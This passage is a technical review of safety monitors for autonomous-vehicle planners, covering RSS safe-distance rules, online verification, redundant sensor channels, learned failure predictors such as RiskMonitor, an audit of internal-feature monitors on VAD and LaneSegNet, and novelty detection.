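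As an illustration, suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s. The rear car has a response time of 0.5 s, during which it may accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at up to 8 m/s². The safe gap is then 7.5 + 0.25 + 32.0 − 14.1 = 25.7 m. If the rear car's minimum braking rate is 6 m/s² instead, 15.0 m is enough.

If the gap is shorter than the safe distance, the rear car must brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder once the response time has passed, and continue until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. A monitor can therefore flag any plan that lacks the required braking. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that starts with a safe gap and always responds this way never hits the car in front, as long as that car does not reverse or brake harder than $b_{\max}$. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) applies formal verification to these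 rules for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars approaching each other, which must both brake.

The guarantee is only as good as the chosen values. Setting $b_{\max}$ to infinity covers any braking by the front car but treats every moving car as stationary, which raises the gap in the example to 39.8 m. The authors want regulators to set these values because the values determine what drivers may assume about one another.

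The proof takes the perceived position and speed of the other car as given. RSS requires the car to allow for a road user in any spot hidden from view, within limits on reasonable behaviour, though it may assume that a child behind a parked car will not run into its path. If the detector misses a pedestrian in plain view, however, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat this as a sensing error, which engineers have to make sufficiently rare by other means.

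### Keeping a verified way out

RSS limits how the car may accelerate and steer. Online verification goes further by keeping a complete escape path ready at all times. In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) aim for what they call legal safety, which means the car never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules.

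*An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, by Pek, Koschi and Althoff, describes a system that computes, in each planning cycle, every position that each detected road user could legally reach. The system assumes a limit on acceleration, no reversing, and no lane changes into oncoming lanes, and it drops an assumption for any road user who breaks it. It then takes the first part of the planner's intended path and attaches a fail-safe path that brings the car to a safe state, such as a stop on the shoulder. The car may proceed if the space it could occupy along the combined path, including steering and sensor errors, does not overlap the space others could occupy. If the system cannot find such a path, the car follows the fail-safe path from the previous cycle, which already allowed for every legal move by the others.

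The system verifies only the first part of the intended path because the reachable areas grow quickly. With the 8 m/s² acceleration limit that Pek, Koschi and Althoff use for vehicles, a car can be 4 m ahead of its constant-speed position after one second and 36 m ahead after three. Over a long horizon, these areas would fill the road and every plan would fail the check.

*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes a trade-off between making the fail-safe manoeuvre comfortable and rarely needing it. Gentle braking takes longer, so the system has to rule out collisions further into the future and will more often fail to do so.

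This approach suits an end-to-end planner because the verifier needs only the planned path and a list of obstacles. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues tested it on critical urban scenes recorded in real traffic, and their car executed only safe paths, even with a planner that ignored other road users. Running the method in a car is harder. In another paper, Pek and co-authors write that existing online verification was too slow for planners that replan 20 or more times a second and could not guarantee safety for arbitrary plans and traffic situations over an unlimited time.

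Xiong and colleagues object that verification relies on accurate predictions of other road users, which an end-to-end planner does not guarantee. This criticism is fair for any check that uses the planner's forecasts, but it applies less to this framework, which considers all legal movements. The framework's weak point is that it cannot account for undetected obstacles, although it allows for errors in a detected obstacle's measured position and speed up to a set bound.

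### What the planner missed

In one of Xiong and colleagues' simulated runs, UniAD fails to detect a bus directly ahead. If the overlap check, RSS and the verifier used UniAD's object list as input, they would all pass a plan that drives into the bus. The overlap check would have no box for the bus, RSS would not compute the gap to it, and the verifier would not account for the area the bus could reach.

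On nuScenes, undetected objects account for 10.6% of the collisions for UniAD and up to 20.7% for VAD. UniAD's figure may be too low, since the test excluded frames in which it tracked no vehicles. These shares are still well below the 39% to 55% of collisions that the overlap rule misses, so many of the rule's misses must involve agents that the planner detected but misplaced or mispredicted. Considering all legal movements would help with the mispredicted agents. Catching undetected agents requires information from outside the planner's object list. Learned monitors that use the planner's internal features can catch some of them.

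### Testing a plan against a known fault

A car can miss some objects without consequence, such as a parked car far from its route, and braking for every perception error would make it useless. In *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles*, Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues (2024) from the University of Southern California and NVIDIA Research therefore ask whether a plan stays safe given a particular perception fault. They call their network SPARQ.

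SPARQ needs a separate perception monitor to report the fault, for example a missing car, with its position and speed. It combines this report with the object list, the map and the plan, and classifies the plan as safe, risky or critical. If the plan is unsafe, SPARQ scores a batch of alternatives and proposes a better one.

The training data come from nuPlan, a public driving dataset. Chakraborty and colleagues pick a spot in a recorded scene, delete an agent near it, and have a planner make plans for the scene without that agent. They then put the agent back and score the plans against ranked traffic rules, with collision avoidance at the top. If no agent is near the spot, they add an extra one only to the version of the scene used for scoring. SPARQ learns to predict the score from the incomplete scene and the fault report.

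On validation scenes, SPARQ caught 92% of the critical plans, and 72% of the plans it flagged were critical. A reachability check flags any plan that crosses the area the missing agent could reach. Its most cautious version caught 99% of the critical plans, but only 30% of its alarms were correct. In two examples that the team examined closely, the reachability check accepted only a complete stop. SPARQ can score about 256 plans in 0.024 seconds, fast enough to run alongside a planner.

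These tests were narrower than real driving. SPARQ always received the missing agent's state, and the correct answers came from the same scoring rules used in training. The planner was a conventional one that works from an object list. To check an end-to-end planner, SPARQ would need such a list and, above all, a way to detect the missing pedestrian.

### A second, separately built stack

One way to notice is to perceive the scene twice. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes a system in which one channel builds a complete model of the surroundings from cameras alone, and another builds one from only radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). Usually, all these sensors contribute to a single model. According to Mobileye's *AV safety demands true redundancy*, each model passes through RSS separately, and the company ran two development fleets, one for each channel, to make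 sure that neither depended on the other.

The case for this design rests on a short calculation by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. Three subsystems judge whether a situation is dangerous, and the majority decides. Suppose each has at most a probability $p$ per hour of missing a danger, and the same probability of reporting one that does not exist. The probability that the majority makes either mistake is then at most

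$$6\,c\,p^2$$

where $c$ limits how much more often two subsystems fail together than they would by pure chance. If $c$ is 1 and $p$ is one in 100,000, the bound is 6 in ten billion, which meets the authors' target of one in a billion per hour. Each subsystem then needs testing on the order of 100,000 hours of driving, instead of a billion hours for the whole system.

The bound depends on $c$. If joint failures are 100 times more common than they would be by chance, the bound is 60 times the target. Testing each subsystem separately measures $p$ but not $c$, and at these rates a particular pair would fail together only about once in 100 million hours. The authors therefore rely on the physics of the sensors. Radar works in bad weather but can react to irrelevant metal objects, while cameras have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but it tends to make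 cameras miss objects and lidar report false ones. This argument is plausible for sensors, but it does not cover what the channels share, such as the RSS parameters. If drivers brake harder than those parameters allow for, both channels will accept too short a gap.

With only two channels, a majority vote can't settle a disagreement. Suppose each misses 1% of dangers and raises a false alarm in 1% of safe situations, independently of the other. If the car brakes whenever either channel signals danger, it misses one danger in 10,000 but brakes needlessly in about 2% of safe situations. If it brakes only when both do, it misses about 2% of dangers but brakes needlessly in one safe situation in 10,000. Needless braking is also a hazard, since at high speed the car behind may not stop in time. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* summarises a 2025 talk that covered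 this choice for three sensors, including a worst-case option in which the car brakes if any one of them detects danger.

The design requires extra sensors, more computing power and a second development effort. Another Mobileye page, also titled *True Redundancy*, argues that it saves money on validation because a channel needs tens of thousands of hours of data, while a system that merges its sensors early needs hundreds of millions. The page adds that the car can keep driving if one channel fails. Mobileye sells this design, and the saving assumes that the channels fail independently. To keep driving, the car must also know which channel has failed, and a disagreement between two channels does not reveal that.

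An option that takes fewer resources is to pair the planner with a simpler supervisor that only decides whether the road ahead is clear enough to continue. In a camera-only car, even a separately trained detector using the same images would catch some of the objects the planner misses, though it would fail just as the planner does when the sun shines straight into the lens.

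## Training a monitor on the planner's outputs and internal features

The overlap rule misses about half of all collisions because it treats the planner's predicted boxes as correct. A monitor trained on thousands of past plans with known outcomes can allow for the planner's typical errors. It can also use the planner's internal features, which contain more information about the scene than the boxes. Researchers disagree about how much those features help.

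### Predicting the planner's own loss

Loss prediction is a general method for estimating when a network's output is wrong. A loss measures how far an output is from the correct answer, and in a moving car the correct answer arrives too late. A second, smaller network therefore estimates the loss from features inside the first one. Earlier researchers applied this to models with only a few losses, such as image classifiers. Xiong and colleagues adapted it to end-to-end planners and call the result RiskMonitor. They build it in four steps:

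1. Run a released planner over the recordings with its weights frozen, and store the tokens and the plan for every frame.
2. Compute the collision loss of each plan from the annotated future positions of other road users.
3. Label the plan 1 if this loss is positive and 0 if it is zero.
4. Train a small network to predict the label from the stored features.

Adding the monitor cannot make the driving worse because the planner stays frozen. Storing the features lets the team train many versions of the monitor without running the planner again.

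A planner has many losses, and the choice of loss determines what the monitor warns about. A monitor trained on the imitation loss would predict disagreement with human drivers. Xiong and colleagues wanted to predict danger, so they chose the collision loss. Earlier loss predictors estimated the size of the loss, whereas RiskMonitor predicts only whether the collision loss is positive, which matches the failure label.

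### RiskMonitor-T: the plan attends to the agents

The first version, RiskMonitor-T, uses the planning token and one token for each agent. Both come from the layers just before the planner turns them into waypoints and predicted paths. The planner keeps a separate vector for each of an agent's possible paths, and a small layer merges these into a single vector $h_a$. The planning token $h_{\text{plan}}$ then attends to all the agents:

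$$w_a=\operatorname{softmax}_a\!\left(\frac{(h_{\text{plan}}W^Q)\cdot(h_aW^K)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right),\qquad z=\sum_a w_a\,h_aW^V$$

The matrices $W^Q$, $W^K$ and $W^V$ are learned, and $d_k$ is the length of the vectors in the comparison. Each agent receives a weight $w_a$, and the weights add up to one. The monitor runs several of these comparisons in parallel and joins the results. A small network then converts $z$ into a risk score between 0 and 1:

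$$P=\sigma\big(\text{MLP}(z)\big)$$

Here MLP is a small fully connected network, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The monitor learns how much weight to give each agent from the training labels, not from a preset rule. For example, it may learn to give a crossing car more weight than a parked one behind the ego vehicle if doing so predicts the labels better.

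### Learning from rare failures

About 7% to 8% of the plans are failures, so a network that labels every plan safe is right more than 92% of the time. Xiong and colleagues counter this imbalance in two ways.

One way to reduce the imbalance between safe plans and failures is bagging, which means training several networks on different parts of the data and averaging their scores. The safe plans are split into four parts, and each of four networks is trained on one part plus all the failures. Each training set then has about three safe plans per failure instead of twelve.

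The other is the focal loss, which reduces the influence of easy examples:

$$L=-\alpha\,(1-p)^{2}\log p$$

In this formula, $p$ is the probability that the monitor assigned to the correct label. The loss is multiplied by 0.01 for an example with $p=0.9$ and by 0.25 for one with $p=0.5$. The thousands of plans on empty roads therefore contribute little once the monitor has learned to recognise them. The factor $\alpha$ is 0.75 for failures and 0.25 for safe plans, which offsets the remaining three-to-one imbalance.

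These corrections give failures far more weight in training than they have on the road, so a monitor score of 0.5 does not mean a 50% chance of collision. The scores rank plans by risk, and someone still has to choose the alarm threshold from data.

### RiskMonitor-G: adding the geometry

RiskMonitor-T has to work out from the tokens how close each agent will come to the plan. The planner has already decoded those tokens into boxes and paths, so the distances are easy to compute directly. RiskMonitor-G adds them as a vector $g_a$ of 119 numbers for each agent:

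- 24 numbers give the agent's position relative to the ego vehicle at each of the six waypoints, for the agent's most probable path, in two coordinate frames.
- 72 give the same offsets for all six possible paths, and six give the probabilities of those paths.
- 17 describe the agent's box: its size, heading, class, current position and detection confidence.

The monitor adds this information to the agent's token and also computes a separate risk score $r_a$ for each agent:

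$$\tilde h_a=\operatorname{ReLU}(Wh_a)+\text{MLP}_g(g_a),\qquad r_a=\text{MLP}_r\big([h_{\text{plan}},\tilde h_a,g_a]\big)$$

$$P=\sigma\!\left(\text{MLP}(z)+\max_a r_a\right)$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. The planning token attends to the agents as before, now with $\tilde h_a$ in place of $h_a$.

The monitor takes the maximum over agents because a collision with any one of them is a failure. Attention alone produces a weighted average, in which a dozen harmless cars can dilute the contribution of one dangerous cyclist. Suppose the attention part gives −1.5 and the agents score −2.1, 0.3 and 2.5. Adding the highest score to the attention part gives 1.0, which corresponds to a risk of 0.73. Without the last agent the risk would be 0.23. Adding ten more harmless cars would leave the maximum unchanged. The agent with the highest score is also a natural one to check first when an engineer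 reviews an alarm.

### Results on four planners

Xiong and colleagues trained the monitors on the 700 nuScenes training scenes and tested them on the 150 validation scenes. They designed RiskMonitor-G using part of UniAD's training data, then applied it unchanged to the other three planners. For comparison, they also trained a simpler two-layer network on the planning token alone. The brackets give 95% intervals.

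| Planner | Monitor | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | planning token only | 0.810 (0.762–0.852) | 0.31 (0.23–0.41) |
| UniAD | RiskMonitor-T | 0.824 (0.777–0.864) | 0.36 (0.25–0.47) |
| UniAD | RiskMonitor-G | 0.903 (0.859–0.940) | 0.62 (0.49–0.73) |
| VAD | planning token only | 0.770 (0.720–0.815) | 0.20 (0.15–0.26) |
| VAD | RiskMonitor-T | 0.851 (0.819–0.881) | 0.40 (0.30–0.49) |
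| VAD | RiskMonitor-G | 0.907 (0.883–0.927) | 0.51 (0.41–0.60) |
| GenAD | planning token only | 0.811 (0.768–0.850) | 0.37 (0.28–0.46) |
| GenAD | RiskMonitor-T | 0.873 (0.837–0.904) | 0.46 (0.37–0.55) |
| GenAD | RiskMonitor-G | 0.903 (0.873–0.928) | 0.56 (0.48–0.64) |
| SparseDrive | planning token only | 0.800 (0.754–0.838) | 0.25 (0.18–0.33) |
| SparseDrive | RiskMonitor-T | 0.876 (0.847–0.903) | 0.46 (0.36–0.55) |
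| SparseDrive | RiskMonitor-G | 0.908 (0.880–0.931) | 0.55 (0.46–0.63) |

RiskMonitor-G reaches an AUROC of 0.903 to 0.908 across the four planners and outperforms RiskMonitor-T on each of them by a statistically significant margin in both measures.

RiskMonitor-T, a trained network that uses only tokens, is less convincing. Its average precision does not differ significantly on any planner from that of the overlap rule, which is a few lines of geometry. The two make different mistakes, though. The rule is more precise among the plans it flags, while RiskMonitor-T is more precise among the collisions that the rule scores as zero. On UniAD, adding the agent tokens to the planning token brought no significant gain.

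Even RiskMonitor-G does not clearly beat the rule on every planner. On SparseDrive, its average precision is 7.1 percentage points higher, but the interval (−0.9 to 14.9) includes zero.

### One result in counts

About 77 of 1,000 VAD plans count as collisions under this label, which includes passing too close. The table shows how many false alarms the measured precision implies.

| Collisions caught | Overlap rule | RiskMonitor-T | RiskMonitor-G |
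|---|---|---|---|
| 23 of 77 | 9 | 26 | 13 |
| 38 of 77 | 100 | 70 | 44 |
| 54 of 77 | 429 | 183 | 90 |

Catching half the collisions with RiskMonitor-G produces about 44 false alarms, though the interval on its precision is consistent with anywhere from 26 to 75. For catching only the most obvious third of the collisions, the rule is at least as good and needs no training. The learned monitor becomes worthwhile further down the ranking, where the rule's scores are all zero.

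On nuScenes, 1,000 plans cover just over eight minutes of driving. Many of the 44 false alarms will come from neighbouring frames of the same situation, so a driver would notice fewer separate events, but the rate is still far too high for use in a car.

### Where the gain comes from

To find out which part of RiskMonitor-G matters, Xiong and colleagues added the changes one at a time on UniAD. Including all tracked agents instead of only vehicles, and changing the training slightly, made no significant difference. Adding the geometry raised average precision from 0.34 to 0.53, and scoring each agent separately raised it to 0.62.

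Two other additions did not help. Without the agent scores, three layers of attention gave 0.49, compared with 0.53 for one layer. Adding the overlap of the boxes to the full monitor's inputs left average precision at about 0.61, probably because the network can already derive the overlap from the relative positions.

Mixup, a common technique that trains a network on blends of two random examples, nearly cancelled the gain. It did no harm to RiskMonitor-T, but it reduced RiskMonitor-G's average precision from 0.62 to 0.39, probably because averaging positions from two unrelated scenes produces distances that no longer match the label. Checking the training code for such defaults could prevent a similar loss when adapting the monitor.

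The test scenes also differ from the training scenes in a way the monitor cannot fix. When Xiong and colleagues plotted UniAD's planning tokens in two dimensions, tokens from the same driving sequence formed clusters, and many training sequences were separated from the test sequences. A monitor can therefore learn features of particular streets that do not carry over to new ones. The results above already include this effect, since the validation scenes were new to the monitor, but those scenes all come from nuScenes, and the monitor's performance could drop further in another country.

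### Objects the planner never detected

The overlap rule cannot catch the 10.6% to 20.7% of collisions that involve an undetected object. A monitor that uses internal features might catch them, because the planning token contains information from the whole scene as well as the listed agents.

Xiong and colleagues set each monitor's threshold so that the monitor flagged 10% of the safe plans, then counted how many collisions of each kind it caught.

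| Planner | Undetected object: RiskMonitor-T | Undetected object: RiskMonitor-G | Detected object: RiskMonitor-T | Detected object: RiskMonitor-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 13% | 18% | 57% | 79% |
| VAD | 43% | 75% | 57% | 70% |
| GenAD | 48% | 64% | 66% | 77% |
| SparseDrive | 52% | 78% | 65% | 73% |

On VAD and SparseDrive, RiskMonitor-G catches undetected objects about as often as detected ones. The analysis counts an object as undetected if the planner gave it a confidence below 0.2 or placed it more than 2 m from its true position. For VAD, GenAD and SparseDrive, however, the monitors receive the 100 most confident candidates with no minimum confidence. These can still include a pedestrian to whom the planner gave low confidence or the wrong position, with a box and a predicted path. For at least some of the cases, this is a simpler explanation than the one Xiong and colleagues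 give for RiskMonitor-T, which is that the tokens contain objects missing from the list.

UniAD passes on only the agents it tracks, so its monitors do not get these low-confidence detections. On UniAD, RiskMonitor-G caught 7 of 40 collisions with undetected objects, and RiskMonitor-T caught 5. These counts are small, and the difference between the two monitors for undetected objects is not significant on any of the planners. Still, the pattern suggests that giving a monitor the planner's low-confidence detections as well as the final list would be an easy precaution.

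### Planners that receive an object list

Some planners take a list of objects and a map as input instead of camera images. Detection errors, such as missed pedestrians, then occur outside the planner, so a monitor can focus on planning errors. *REDOUBT* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor for four such planners: PlanTF, PLUTO, GameFormer and PlanScope. One part checks for unfamiliar traffic scenes, and the other predicts violations from the frozen planner's internal encoding of the scene.

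Its training labels are graded before they become yes or no. Wang and colleagues cover the car's footprint with circles of radius $R$ and measure the distance $d$ from each circle's centre to the nearest obstacle or road edge. The penalties for a circle are

$$\varphi_{\text{collision}}=\max\big(0,\ e^{R-d}-1\big),\qquad \varphi_{\text{off-road}}=\max(0,\ R-d)$$

The collision penalty grows faster as the car gets closer to an obstacle. If $R$ is 1.2 m, the penalty is 0.65 for an obstacle 0.7 m from the centre and 1.72 for one 0.2 m away. The team adds up the penalties over the circles, averages the totals over the plan and labels the plan a violation if the result exceeds a threshold. This produces training labels without simulating thousands of crashes.

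The test, in contrast, used violations from closed-loop simulation on nuPlan, where other vehicles react to the car. Wang and colleagues report an average AUROC across the four planners of 0.757 for at-fault collisions and 0.795 for leaving the drivable area. A score based only on the probabilities that the planner assigned to its candidate paths had an AUROC of 0.657 for collisions and 0.671 for leaving the drivable area. The final monitor combines the planner's outputs with its internal features, and without the planner's probabilities its AUROC for collisions drops to 0.721. Running the monitor adds 3 to 11 milliseconds per plan.

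Training on a geometric label and testing on simulated violations is a sound design, and the result is encouraging given how much can happen between a plan and a crash. But the only baseline is the planner's confidence, which is a weak one. The comparison doesn't show whether the car's speed and planned path would have worked as well as the internal encoding.

### The audit: what the plan already gives away

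Advani and colleagues put exactly this question to VAD in September 2026. Their audit asks three things about a monitor that uses internal features:

1. Do failures become more common when the features look unusual compared with the training data?
2. Can a small network, trained on labelled failures, predict them from the features?
3. Does adding the features improve a monitor that already has the information available outside the network?

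Most published studies of monitors don't go beyond the second question. A positive answer shows that the features contain information about failures, but the same information may be easier to get elsewhere.

For VAD, one monitor received the internal features, which were the 512 numbers from which the planner computes its waypoints. A second monitor received 24 numbers: nine for the ego state, three for the navigation command and twelve for the coordinates of the six planned waypoints. Both used the same small network, and a third monitor combined all 536 inputs. None received a list of other road users.

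| Failure label | Internal features | State, command and plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADE above 2 m | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| ADE above 2 m or collision | 0.844 | 0.900 | 0.890 |
| Sideways error above 1 m | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Final heading off by more than 10° | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Road boundary contact | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |
| Agent within 1 m | 0.705 | 0.703 | not listed |

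For displacement, the internal features gave an AUROC of 0.868, compared with 0.924 from speed, command and path. Adding the features to those 24 numbers brought no statistically significant gain under any label, and for most labels the combined monitor scored slightly lower. The features may still be useful, because 512 extra inputs also give a small network more chances to learn accidental patterns, which could offset any benefit.

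Whether access to internal features appears to help depends on which monitor is used for comparison. For the combined label of displacement or collision, the internal features reached 0.844. A monitor with ego state and command reached 0.753, and one with the plan and command reached 0.815, so a team that had tested only one of these would have reported that internal access helps. A monitor with ego state, command and the plan reached 0.900, higher than the internal features.

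If an engineer discards the 20% of plans that the monitor rates riskiest, the share of failures among the rest falls from 31.4% to 20.0% with the internal features, 17.1% with the 24 numbers, and 17.6% with everything combined.

For labels based on the human path, the comparison may be circular. ADE is calculated from the planned path, and a faster car has more room to deviate from the human in three seconds. A monitor given speed and waypoints may simply have learned that fast driving and turns produce larger errors. Advani and colleagues raise this objection and answer it with the labels for boundary contact and clearance, which depend on maps and road users that the 24 numbers do not include. Even on these labels, the internal features do worse than the 24 numbers for boundary contact and about the same for clearance.

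The clearance results are weak for all the monitors, however. A monitor with no information about other road users reaches 0.703, so it must rely on circumstances that accompany close passes, such as speed or the type of manoeuvre. The internal features do no better, which is a poor result for this way of using them but weaker evidence of what a better monitor could extract.

### The same audit on a lane-mapping network

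Advani and colleagues repeated the audit on LaneSegNet, a network that draws a map of the surrounding lanes from camera images. A frame counts as a failure if the predicted lanes are, on average, more than 0.5 m from the matching real lanes.

A monitor using the internal image and bird's-eye-view features predicted these failures with an AUROC of 0.780. A monitor using only the finished lanes, summarised in 167 numbers such as confidence, length, curvature and the distance between near-duplicates, reached 0.825. Adding the internal features to the second monitor changed its AUROC by −0.014 (interval −0.035 to 0.008). Training the two monitors separately and combining their scores gave a gain of 0.007 (interval −0.002 to 0.015).

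So the finding extends beyond VAD and path errors. Strange-looking lanes, such as kinked or duplicated ones, are a good sign that the map is wrong. But the label only measures lanes with a match, so it ignores lanes that the network missed altogether. Missed lanes leave little trace in the output, so internal features would have the best chance of helping with these failures.

### Same planner, same margin, different answers

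Both studies tested VAD on nuScenes with a one-metre margin. Every monitor in the audit had an AUROC of about 0.70, while RiskMonitor reached 0.85 to 0.91.

| | Advani and colleagues | Xiong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Label | planned footprint within 1 m of a vehicle or pedestrian | positive collision loss with a 1 m safety distance, any annotated object |
| Boxes of other road users | turned to fit each one | aligned with the coordinate axes |
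| Frames | 5,119 | 6,019 |
| Share of failures | 12.8% | 7.7% |
| Planning token | 0.705 | 0.770 |
| Planning and agent tokens | 0.697 (32 agents) | 0.851 (100 agents) |
| Agents' predicted paths added | not tested | 0.907 |
| Ego state, command and plan | 0.703 | not tested |

The row for the planning token is the most useful because both teams appear to have used the same 512 numbers from the same planner. The gap of 0.065 in that row must therefore come from the label, the frames or the training, rather than from better inputs.

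The choice of frames explains only part of the difference in failure rates. The audit uses only frames with a complete three-second future, which removes the last six frames of each of the 150 scenes. Even if all 463 of Xiong and colleagues' collisions fell in the remaining frames, their failure rate would be 9.0%, well below the audit's 12.8%. The margin around the car probably explains the rest. For instance, adding a metre to the car's total width adds only half a metre on each side. A narrower margin picks out clearer conflicts, which are easier to tell from ordinary driving, so it would raise the AUROC. The two studies' average precision cannot be compared because their failure rates differ.

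Xiong and colleagues' rule for labeling collisions uses boxes aligned with the axes. A car 4.6 m long and 1.9 m wide that stands at 45 degrees to the axes fills a box 4.6 m square, so a plan that passes it safely can be labeled a collision. RiskMonitor-G receives the size and heading of every box, so it can learn to predict these false collisions. Some of its success may therefore come from predicting the labeling rule rather than danger.

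The most puzzling difference was in the effect of agent tokens. In the audit, a monitor in which the plan attends to 32 agent tokens, much like RiskMonitor-T, did no better than the planning token alone. Xiong and colleagues found that agent tokens added 0.08. Besides using a different label, they used more agents, the focal loss and an average of four networks, and any of these differences could explain the discrepancy.

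The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to from the numbers alone. Xiong and colleagues found that the agent tokens helped on VAD, but so did the agents' boxes and predicted paths, which are outputs of the planner. Advani and colleagues also found the planner's outputs useful, but none of the outputs their monitor received described other road users, which probably explains why it struggled to predict who would come within a metre.

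### A linear monitor in closed-loop simulation

Liang and colleagues published a further comparison in October 2026, after the audit, using failures from simulated drives in Bench2Drive. Their monitor SRP is much simpler than RiskMonitor. It multiplies each token $x_n$ by a fixed set of learned weights, with one set for agents, one for the ego vehicle and one for the map, to get a score $\ell_n$. It then combines the scores of all $N$ tokens:

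$$g=\tau\log\left(\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}e^{\ell_n/\tau}\right)$$

The result lies between the average and the maximum, and a smaller $\tau$ brings it closer to the maximum. Like RiskMonitor-G's agent scores, it lets a single dangerous road user stand out. Dividing by $N$ keeps a crowded scene from scoring high just because it has many tokens. The whole monitor has 800 to 2,300 parameters.

SRP was compared with a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, trained on changes in the planner's recent plans and controls. Both predict whether, within the next two seconds, the vehicle will collide, violate a traffic light or stop sign, or leave its route.

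| Planner | Plan and control changes: AUROC | SRP: AUROC | Plan and control changes: average precision | SRP: average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 0.791 | 0.833 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| UniAD | 0.749 | 0.868 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| VAD | 0.790 | 0.853 | 0.26 | 0.32 |

This favours internal features, especially on UniAD. But SRP was also trained to predict the type of failure, and the regression was not. When Liang and colleagues removed this extra task on DriveTransformer, SRP's average precision fell to 0.224, slightly below the regression's 0.231. They acknowledge that the comparison does not separate the effect of the features from the effect of the training. The audit's third question also requires adding the tokens to the regression's inputs, which they did not do.

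### What a common test would need

None of these studies includes the experiment that would settle the matter. Xiong and colleagues added geometry to the tokens, but their ablation has no version with the geometry alone. Advani and colleagues left out the planner's list of agents. A common test on VAD would train the same network, on the same frames, with three sets of inputs:

1. ego state, command and plan
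2. the same, plus the agents' boxes and predicted paths relative to the plan, including low-confidence detections
3. all of these, plus the planning and agent tokens

Comparing the second and third sets measures what internal access adds. The team would need to run this comparison under both one-metre labels, with boxes rotated to align with each vehicle in at least one of them, and repeat the training from several random starts. The team should also report results separately for turns and for different speeds.

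The nuScenes validation set, with 150 scenes, may be too small to show clearly whether the tokens help. Xiong and colleagues' interval for the gain in AUROC from RiskMonitor-T to RiskMonitor-G on VAD runs from 0.029 to 0.083. With an interval this wide, a real gain of 0.01 or 0.02 from the tokens could easily go unnoticed, so the audit's "no resolved gain" does not rule out a small one.

Until someone runs this test, it makes sense to start with the planner's outputs. A monitor built on them needs no access to the network's internals, so it can also check a planner from a supplier that exposes only its plan and object list. Tokens are worth adding if they improve that monitor on new scenes. They are most likely to help with objects that are missing even from the low-confidence detections, because the outputs provide no information about those objects.

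## Detecting unfamiliar scenes, uncertain plans and degraded cameras

RiskMonitor must learn from thousands of plans with known outcomes, which cover only events in the recordings. If no recording contains fog, it has no examples of plans that failed because of fog. Other monitors don't need examples of failures. Some check whether a scene resembles the planner's training data, and others check whether repeated runs of the planner agree on a path. Camera checks test whether the images are still usable.

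### Scoring how unfamiliar a scene is

A novelty monitor learns what the planner's features normally look like and gives a high score to frames that differ. Advani and colleagues built one for VAD in four steps:

1. Run the planner over the training scenes and average its features into a short summary of each frame. The summary has 1,024 numbers for the front camera and 256 for the bird's-eye view.
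2. Put the numbers on a common scale and compress them to 128 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the frames differ most.
3. Fit a Gaussian mixture to the results. This describes the training frames as a sum of 32 to 64 bell-shaped clusters.
4. For each new frame $x$, compute how improbable it is under this mixture.

The score is the negative log likelihood:

$$s(x)=-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,\mathcal N(x;\mu_k,\Sigma_k)$$

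Here $\pi_k$ is the share of frames in cluster $k$, $\mu_k$ is its centre and $\Sigma_k$ is its spread. For a single one-dimensional cluster with a standard deviation of 1, a frame at the centre scores 0.9 and a frame three standard deviations away scores 5.4.

Advani and colleagues tested the scores on VAD's plans, counting a plan as a failure if it led to a collision or averaged more than 2 m from the human path. They also tested the scores on the lane-mapping network LaneSegNet, where lane errors above 0.5 m counted as failures. The last column gives the AUROC of a monitor they trained on labelled failures, using the same features.

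| Network | Features | Novelty: AUROC | Trained on failures: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | front camera | 0.500 | not tested |
| VAD | bird's-eye view | 0.526 | not tested |
| LaneSegNet | all cameras, averaged | 0.636 | not tested |
| LaneSegNet | road area of each camera image | 0.679 | 0.753 |
| LaneSegNet | bird's-eye view, in quarters | 0.729 | 0.773 |

Novelty is close to useless on VAD, where its average precision was 0.31 for the front camera and 0.32 for the bird's-eye view, and guessing would score 0.31. It works reasonably well on lane maps. At a threshold chosen on training data, the bird's-eye monitor flagged 16% of frames, and the lanes in those frames were off by 0.66 m on average, compared with 0.47 m in the rest.

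Differences between the two tasks could explain this. A junction with worn or complicated markings looks unusual and is also hard to map, whereas VAD's failures under this label often come from driving faster or slower than the human, which has little to do with how unusual the street looks. Advani and colleagues also averaged the features differently. For VAD, they averaged over the whole grid of 40,000 cells, so a pedestrian who occupies a few cells barely changes the result. For LaneSegNet, they averaged each quarter of the grid separately. Averaging over smaller areas might therefore work better on VAD, though probably not well enough to match monitors trained on failures.

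The test also contains few unfamiliar scenes, because the validation and training recordings come from the same dataset. It shows that the novelty score does not rank ordinary plans by risk, but not whether the score would rise in a snowstorm.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

How unfamiliar a scene looks doesn't determine how dangerous it is. A car can safely drive down a clear street decorated for a festival, even if the street looks like nothing in the training data, while a child stepping out between two parked cars is dangerous on even the most familiar street. Xiong and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Ferreira and colleagues that makes this point about monitors in general and recommends judging them by the wrong outputs they catch rather than the unusual inputs they recognise.

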